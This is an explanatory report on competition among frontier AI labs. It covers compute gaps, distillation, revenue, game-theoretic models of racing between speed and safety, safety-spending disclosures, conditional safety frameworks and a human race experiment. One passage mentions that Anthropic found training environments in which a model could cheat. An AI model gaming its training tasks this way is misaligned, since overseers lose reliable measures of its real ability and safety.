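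Competitors can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. The large labs can copy too, particularly from Chinese labs that publish their methods, so Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can offset a tenfold gap in compute.

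If both labs copy the same share of each other's discoveries, the lab that is behind still benefits more because it has more to copy. This is why A's relative advantage in the opening example fell from 1.5 to 1.2, though A stayed ahead.

Training on a stronger model's output, often called distillation, helps followers most. It takes surprisingly little data, since about four billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

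Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A leader can also reserve its best model for its own staff or selected customers, which leaves followers to learn from an older one.

Chinese labs offer the best test of how far these methods go. Most release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this openness lets them work close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute, because wide use leads to further improvements. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

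The latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models, from October 2026, covers cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Across all abilities, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months measured in October 2025.

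Other estimates range more widely:

- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap looked like two months.
- Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3%.
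- The headline of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a non-public programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A lab can't tune its model to a test it hasn't seen, so the non-public result is probably a better measure of general ability. The size of the gap also depends on the direction of comparison, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A model may match what the leader could do six months ago, yet its developer may need a year to reach what the leader can do today.

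If capability depended only on compute, and the leaders' compute quadrupled every year, a lab with a tenth as much would trail by roughly 20 months. If every lab also used the same methods, and these became three times as efficient each year, the lag would be roughly 11 months. Most measured lags are between four and eight months. Chinese labs therefore seem to get more from each unit of compute than their American rivals, probably in part by learning from American models, although they still haven't taken the lead.

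### From capability to customers

A lead in capability brings in money only if customers will pay for it. Businesses can use cheaper models for routine work, and many already do. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

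OpenRouter's figures overstate the shift because most people who use Claude don't access it through OpenRouter. A developer's share of usage also differs greatly from its share of revenue. If a business moves 60% of its work to a model that costs a sixth as much, its total spending halves, and the cheaper model's developer gets only a fifth of what remains. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Long contracts and the cost of security checks on a new supplier also keep customers from leaving.

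The American leaders can also lose ground to each other. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was growing rapidly. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $65 billion in August, by Cloutier and colleagues' estimate, although OpenAI had used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

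Part of that difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was about $70 billion in September when counted the same way. It is fairer to conclude that Anthropic earned about as much as OpenAI after starting the year with roughly two-thirds as much compute.

Two months of flat revenue don't show that OpenAI's commitments were a mistake either. Most of the capacity OpenAI plans to buy doesn't exist yet, so it can't have affected revenue in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had bought expensive short-term compute because it had ordered too little, much as Kim had predicted in the spring. A larger early order would have helped Anthropic serve the customers it won.

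### The evidence that compute matters

The leading American labs ranked in the same order by compute at the end of 2025 as by capability a few months later. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the scores are for leading models released between February and April 2026.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
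| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

The match is suggestive, but four labs are a small sample and the scores differ by less than their margins of error. Success may also explain some of the spending, since a lab with a good model finds it easier to raise money for chips.

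In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Unlike outside researchers, Google can see which changes improved its model. But it didn't separate the effects of the two causes, so outsiders can't tell how much the compute contributed.

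SpaceX and Meta are also evidence that spending helps. Both spent heavily while their models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026) describes how they had closed much of the gap by August 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on an index of overall ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Musk's comment about Opus 5.5 came three months later, so SpaceX had reached the leading group but could not keep up with the best model in it. A start-up with equally good researchers but little money would probably not have got that far.

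### Whether AI research could make a lead decisive

Labs increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could make an early advantage in compute more valuable. In the square-root example, four times the compute only doubled research speed because the number of researchers stayed the same. If AI systems do the research, a lab with four times the compute can run four times as many of these systems and four times as many experiments, so it works four times as fast.

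Better models may also speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose two labs start with a capability of 1, and one works twice as fast as the other. The table compares their progress when research speed stays constant and when it rises in proportion to capability.

| | Leader after two years | Rival after two years | Rival reaches the leader's two-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant research speed | 5 | 3 | After four years |
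| Speed rises with capability | 54.6 | 7.4 | After four years |

The feedback greatly increases the leader's advantage, but the rival still needs exactly twice as long to reach any given level. Such a lead becomes decisive if the leader can do something irreversible before the rival catches up, such as winning most of the market or securing the next several years of chips. If replacing human researchers with AI also made the leader work four times as fast, the rival would need eight years instead of four.

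The leader could lose some of this advantage by selling access to its best model, since rivals could then use the same AI in their own research. Keeping the model private would protect the lead but give up revenue that could pay for more compute. However good its AI researchers become, they would still need chips for experiments, so delays in getting memory or power would limit them.

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. It reports that OpenAI's researchers have since been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, though this doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

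Google has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its AI development. In October it reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements are the company's own, and the October one included more measurements. They leave open whether a decisive feedback loop has begun.

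### The cost of staying at the frontier

The price of competing is rising quickly. Matsuoka estimates that one frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. The compute in such a run grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of each calculation falls by only 10% to 25%. At those rates, a run would cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Reproducing the previous generation's abilities would meanwhile cost about $5 million, because developers could start from free open-weight models.

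The final training run is also only a small part of what a lab has to pay for. A $1.5 billion run would take 3% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Much of the rest pays for experiments and serving customers. A lab that can afford only the final run therefore can't stay at the frontier for long, even if it can sell a good, cheap model.

So far, heavy spending looks necessary for leading but not sufficient. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed months behind despite more efficient methods. But a lab can apparently overcome a twofold or threefold disadvantage. Among the five largest American users of compute, OpenAI had almost three times as much as SpaceX at the end of 2025, yet SpaceX matched one of OpenAI's leading models in August 2026.

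The limit lies somewhere between those two, but its exact position is unknown, and it could fall if AI takes over more of the research. A lab near the bottom of the leading group therefore has a strong reason to keep up with its rivals' spending, but the same money would do much less for a lab already well ahead.

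## How rivalry divides resources between speed and safety

A lab can keep up with its rivals without spending more if it moves compute and researchers from safety work to capability research. Safety work includes the research, testing and monitoring that make a model less likely to cause serious harm. A lab that moves faster gets most of the benefit itself, while an accident could also hurt its rivals and the public. Each lab therefore has a reason to take more risk than the labs would choose if they decided together.

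### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

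A team earns 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team earns 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team builds the safe AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team may know its resources but not how hard the problem is. If both set their precautions at 0.8, a team that cuts to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely if that team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared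 with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

With n teams, the same calculation gives precautions of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. Five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. Cutting precautions improves a team's odds of winning by as much as before, but the team now wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it. Enmity increases the danger because it makes losing worse. A larger μ reduces the danger because capability differences then usually decide the winner, so skimping on precautions rarely changes the result.

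The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information adds danger because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will skimp on precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a small advantage has to skimp too. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's precautions can't exceed 0.3, because the second team would otherwise cut its own far enough to win. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can take precautions of 0.6. The second team would have to cut its precautions below 0.3 to win, and it does just as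 well by letting the safer leader succeed.

More information and more teams don't always raise the risk. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are private and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

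The model's scale for precautions is arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which means a careless team that loses the race does no harm.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumed that every competitor uses its technology and that the least restricted one determines the danger. A lab that is stricter than the loosest lab gives up performance without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all labs are therefore equally loose, at a level that depends on the lab that values winning most. Polborn found that having more than two competitors reduces recklessness, because one lab's extra risk is less likely to decide who wins.

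That result depends on the size of the prize. Suppose each lab's lack of restraint is scored from 0 to 1, its chance of winning is proportional to its score, and the chance of disaster equals the highest score among the labs. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a disaster, the risk in the most cautious equilibrium falls from 2.3% with two labs to 1.2% with seven. If the gain is ten times the loss, the risk rises from 29% with two labs to about 34% with three, and is still about 34% with seven. A lab that expects AI to bring it enormous wealth or power is closer to the second case.

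### Dividing a fixed budget

Armstrong and colleagues treated precautions as a handicap in the race but did not consider what else a lab could do with the money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

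In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the lab that builds it safely, and every lab loses 100 if there is a disaster. The chance of disaster equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed. Future gains and losses count for about 10% less with each year of delay. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive in about eight and a half months on average. The table shows what happens when different numbers of equal labs share that budget.

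| Labs | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5.5 years |
| 2 | 22% | 3.3 years |
| 7 | 29% | 2.5 years |

A single lab wants AGI soon but has no competitor to beat. When there are two labs, moving faster also helps each one take the prize from the other, so both spend more on speed even though neither has more money.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, they expect to benefit. In the example, the critical number is three. Three labs spend 25% on speed, so each expects to gain 25 from winning (a third of 75) and lose 25 to disaster. With seven labs, each expects to gain about 10 and lose about 29.

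A lab can't avoid that loss by leaving, because the other six would still build AGI and could still cause a disaster. A lab that left would only give up its chance of winning. Dziuda said in an article from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive can therefore warn about AI, call for industry-wide rules and keep racing without contradiction, although one who cares little about the danger could do the same.

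### What extra resources do

If every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner. Disaster on its arrival becomes less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. The next table compares two budgets, one four times the other. With the smaller budget, a firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI. Each percentage is the share of the budget spent on speed, which is also the chance of disaster.

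| Labs | Smaller budget each | Larger budget each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 27.9% | 29.3% |

Two labs expect to benefit from AGI, so they are impatient for it. When their budgets are small, the wait would be long, so they spend a larger share on speed to shorten it. Larger budgets shorten the wait anyway, so the labs can spend a larger share on safety.

Seven labs expect to lose from AGI, so each would prefer it to arrive later. While budgets are small, each has some reason to hold back, because one lab's restraint can delay AGI noticeably. With larger budgets, the other labs will build AGI soon anyway, and holding back mostly means losing the prize, so each lab spends a larger share of its budget on speed.

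The same tighter limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with two labs. UChicago Harris reports Dziuda's suggestion that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. It is hard to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. There were at least seven serious competitors in late 2026, but the critical number in the example depends on how valuable winning is and how bad a disaster would be, and labs probably disagree widely about both.

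### Why a promise of caution can slow a rival

According to UChicago Harris, a firm can benefit from promising to move more slowly if its competitors believe the promise. In the example with two labs sharing the industry budget, both spend 21.7% on speed. If one makes a binding promise to spend only 18%, the other's best reply is to cut its own share to 20.8%. The chance of disaster falls to 19.5%. The expected payoff of the lab that made the promise rises from 13.1 to 13.5, while its rival's rises to 16.8. The rival slows down because a more cautious competitor is less likely to win soon, and less likely to cause a disaster if it does win.

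The promise must be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first lab would do best to return to spending 21.5% on speed. The promised cut also can't be too large. If the lab promised to spend only 10% on speed, the rival would slow down more, but the first lab's own payoff would fall to 10.4. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, and UChicago Harris explains that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

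The prospect of a larger disaster doesn't necessarily make labs more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when labs choose to deploy AGI and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect their choice. For example, if a lab expects a 20% chance of disaster whether it deploys first or lets a rival do so, a disaster in which it would lose 1,000 adds an expected loss of 200 either way. Only the prize differs, so the lab deploys. But if waiting would reduce the chance to 10%, it would also reduce the lab's expected loss by 100, and the size of the disaster would affect the decision. The result therefore applies best to a lab that believes its own caution wouldn't reduce the risk.

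These models explain the direction of the pressure better than its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar result and calculates how much each cause contributes to racing.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take each firm's resources as given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

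Cheaper compute lets labs buy more for both performance and safety. Whether this makes them safer depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves. Suppose performance rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, and the odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the square root of safety compute. If those odds also fall with the square of performance, a lab that starts with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster and doubles both kinds of compute ends up with a 41% chance. If the odds fall only with the square root of performance, its chance rises to 54%. More expensive compute has the opposite effect in each case, so the memory shortage of 2026 could have made labs safer or less safe. Nobody has measured the relationship between performance and safety well enough to say which.

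A subsidy to one lab can also raise or lower safety. A very large one raises it because the other lab can no longer compete, so the subsidised lab can spend heavily on precautions and still win. This holds only if the subsidised lab cares about winning and not about performance for its own sake. A smaller subsidy can intensify the race and make both labs less safe. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, moderately subsidising the stronger lab is better than helping the weaker one catch up, and giving no subsidy may be better still.

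Helping the more cautious lab can backfire too. Suppose one lab considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does. Subsidising the cautious lab puts pressure on the rival to cut corners, and the cautious lab may not make up for the added danger. Subsidising the less cautious lab relieves the pressure on it, and the cautious lab is reluctant to cut corners in response. Subsidising the less cautious lab was therefore safer in some of the cases Jensen and colleagues tested. They checked these findings by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so they are patterns, not mathematical proofs.

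Cloud companies already provide something like selective subsidies when they offer labs discounts or invest in them. A supplier that supports a lab because of its reputation for caution can't assume that the whole industry will become safer, because the outcome also depends on how strongly the other labs respond.

### When safety sells

The conflict between speed and safety may be weaker than it is in these models, because customers also want safe products. Jensen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and very safe. A company that uses AI to handle customer records or write software has similar reasons to avoid a model that leaks data or deletes files.

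Even partial rewards for safety can substantially reduce risk. In the first example from Armstrong and colleagues, two teams each chose precautions of 0.5. If better reliability offset half of the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, both would choose full precautions. With five teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case where commercial and safety reasons probably overlapped. In spring 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. In April it also froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for roughly a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of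 them, including tasks that a model could cheat on. Fixing such tasks can make a model both safer and more useful, but the work took engineers away from new products.

Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people than against harm to themselves. A bank can test whether a model makes mistakes in the bank's accounts, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon. Even if it could, it would get only a tiny part of the benefit from preventing an attack. The market therefore probably rewards reliability and data security more than work to prevent rare disasters.

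Liability could fill part of this gap by making a lab pay for harm to others. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Consider a lab worth $500 billion that could cause $5 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of that damage by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society but only $5 billion to the lab, even if courts always hold it responsible. Insurance could reward precautions sooner, since an insurer can charge a careful lab less, but an insurer's money is also limited. Neither would help after a disaster that left no working courts.

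The possible rewards of winning also compete with these incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, about 75 times its annual revenue, and xAI at $80 billion, about 800 times its revenue. At those prices, investors were paying mostly for a much larger future market. A lab may accept losing some cautious customers now if it expects to win a large share of that market by moving fast.

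### What labs disclose about safety spending

No frontier developer regularly publishes how much money or compute it devotes to safety. The best recent figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic otherwise plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it workload by workload.

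The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. By Gan's reading of the prospectus, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73% had gone to research and the week was typical, safety would have taken about 4% of the total, or roughly $390 million of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute. This estimate is very rough because the 73% includes free users and internal use. It also excludes salaries, which matter because some safety work needs many people but little compute.

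In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of compute rather than of the whole budget. The benefit of closing the gap is also uncertain. Gan's model assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. In the model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% of compute therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

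A lab can also get compute for safety by giving less to its customers rather than to capability research. In Gan's scenario, a lab that keeps research going at full speed can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% by cutting its customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. This lowers the chance of disaster from an assumed 75% to 58% without delaying any model. A lab worried about falling behind might prefer this option, as long as it didn't lose too many customers to competitors.

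In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created a team called Superalignment for this work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20%.

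The pledge would have become less significant even if OpenAI had kept it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by mid-2023 and set aside 20. After two fourfold increases, it would have 1,600 units, and the 20 would be about 1.3% of the total. A pledge of 20% of future compute would have grown with the company. The episode shows that a lab can abandon a prominent safety commitment with few legal consequences, whereas a chip supplier can enforce a minimum-purchase contract in court. It doesn't show how much competitors contributed to the change, since OpenAI also had customers to serve and went through a leadership crisis then.

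Counting publications is another way to estimate the balance. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), from a personal website, checks whether labs' publications match their reputations. Anthropic is commonly thought to devote the most to safety, and xAI and Meta much less. But a paper can take two weeks or two years. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and publish safety research, so publications probably overstate safety's share of the work.

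Independent ratings cover more companies, but they mostly grade policies and disclosures. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, published an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. None scored above a D for its plans to prevent extreme harm from future AI systems. The low grades could reflect a race that discourages caution, but they could also mean that labs don't know how to control such systems.

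Without regular figures, researchers can't test whether a lab cuts the share of its resources that goes to safety after a rival makes a large commitment. They would need quarterly data on compute and staff from several labs, with a common definition of safety work. That definition would be hard to agree on, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

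### Protections that depend on rivals

Some companies state in their safety frameworks that their safety measures may depend on what competitors do. These frameworks are policies that set out which protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Two labs that followed this last condition couldn't keep lowering their protections below each other's. But a third developer with almost no protections could still lead both to lower theirs.

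Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this condition does not require a competitor to have released a dangerous system first.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let it reduce its required safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with one that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

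The case for clauses like OpenAI's is strongest if the least careful lab determines the danger, as in Polborn's model. A stricter lab then loses business without making the world safer. But if each lab can cause a separate disaster, each lab's protections still matter. If two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one lab cuts its chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 12%.

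The clauses also affect rivals before anyone uses them. A lab that reads OpenAI's framework knows that its own weak protections could lead OpenAI to relax too, which would shrink the lead it gained by cutting corners. That could discourage carelessness, just as the threat of a price war discourages price cuts. But the lab also knows that OpenAI's caution is conditional, so it can't count on a safe competitor even if it is careful itself. This makes the frameworks weaker than the binding promise that slowed the rival in the two-lab example. To get that effect, a lab would have to commit to keeping its protections even if a competitor dropped its own, and let outsiders check that it had kept them.

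## What people and AI models do in experimental races

Players in an online experiment became more likely to take a risk after their opponent had taken one, somewhat like labs that make their safety measures conditional on what rivals do. A greater risk to the players' own winnings affected their choices less than the researchers expected.

### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people who each ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players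 split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns more points in any single round, whatever the opponent does. But at the end, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the winner's share of Unsafe choices. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe a third of the time has a 20% chance of a setback. Tied players each face their own risk, but a loser faces none and keeps the points from each round.

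Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The next table shows how many points a player can expect from always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe.

| Opponent | Always Safe | Always Unsafe, 10% risk | Always Unsafe, 60% risk | Always Unsafe, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whether the opponent chooses Safe or Unsafe, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the opponent's choice. Two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones at these levels, but a Safe player facing an Unsafe opponent earns almost nothing.

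The case for caution should still be much stronger at 90% than at 60%. At 60%, a player choosing between these two plans should prefer Safe only if the opponent is at least 68% likely to play Safe, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis leaves out the first round and covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

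The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles each player picked before the race, to predict their choices. The gamble a player picked did not significantly predict how often they played Unsafe.

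The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and recruited a different mix of people for it. About 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, so the evidence that a lower risk made people less careful is weak.

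The course of each race predicted choices better. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next after a Safe move by the opponent, that chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe move. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later, though the evidence was weaker (coefficient 0.217, p between 0.05 and 0.1).

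The effect of a player's position in the race depended on the players' last moves. After both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead made Unsafe less likely, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficient rose by 0.466 (p = 0.011) and became positive, so each extra step of lead made Unsafe more likely. The table applies the regression to a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if the race were level.

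| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | 52% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more risk-taking mainly among players who had just been cautious. In a simpler regression that ignored these combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

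The result for the opponent's move is firmer, but it also depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a different type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the coefficient for the opponent's move fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057), as did the one for position (p = 0.064). The researchers also didn't assign opponents' moves at random, so earlier events in a race could explain part of the association. Pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random would be a better test.

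### Why the winners took more risks

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compares human players with AI models, reports that human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers. This gap follows from the rules. Every player advances one step per round, plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so the player with more Unsafe choices always wins. The result therefore need not conflict with the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking.

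Suppose A chooses Unsafe in the first three rounds of a nine-round race while B chooses Safe. B is then 1.5 steps behind and chooses Unsafe in three of the last six rounds, while A chooses it in only two. B takes more risks than A after falling behind, but A still wins, with five Unsafe choices in total to B's three. We can't tell from the winners' record whether recklessness helps a real company win.

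### A model of how strategies spread

The race design comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). It models a population of players who race one another and tend to copy those who earn more, so successful strategies spread. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent.

Unsafe players develop s times as fast as safe ones, so they collect the final prize sooner, but each loses everything with probability p. If the prize is worth far more than anything players earn along the way, two safe players do better on average than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s.

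Copying favours safety only when the risk of a setback is higher, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one wins the whole prize. If opponents are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player wins a quarter of the prize on average and an unsafe player wins three-quarters. The unsafe player also wins s times as fast, but gets nothing if there is a setback. The safe player therefore earns more only if the risk of a setback, p, is above 1 − 1/(3s).

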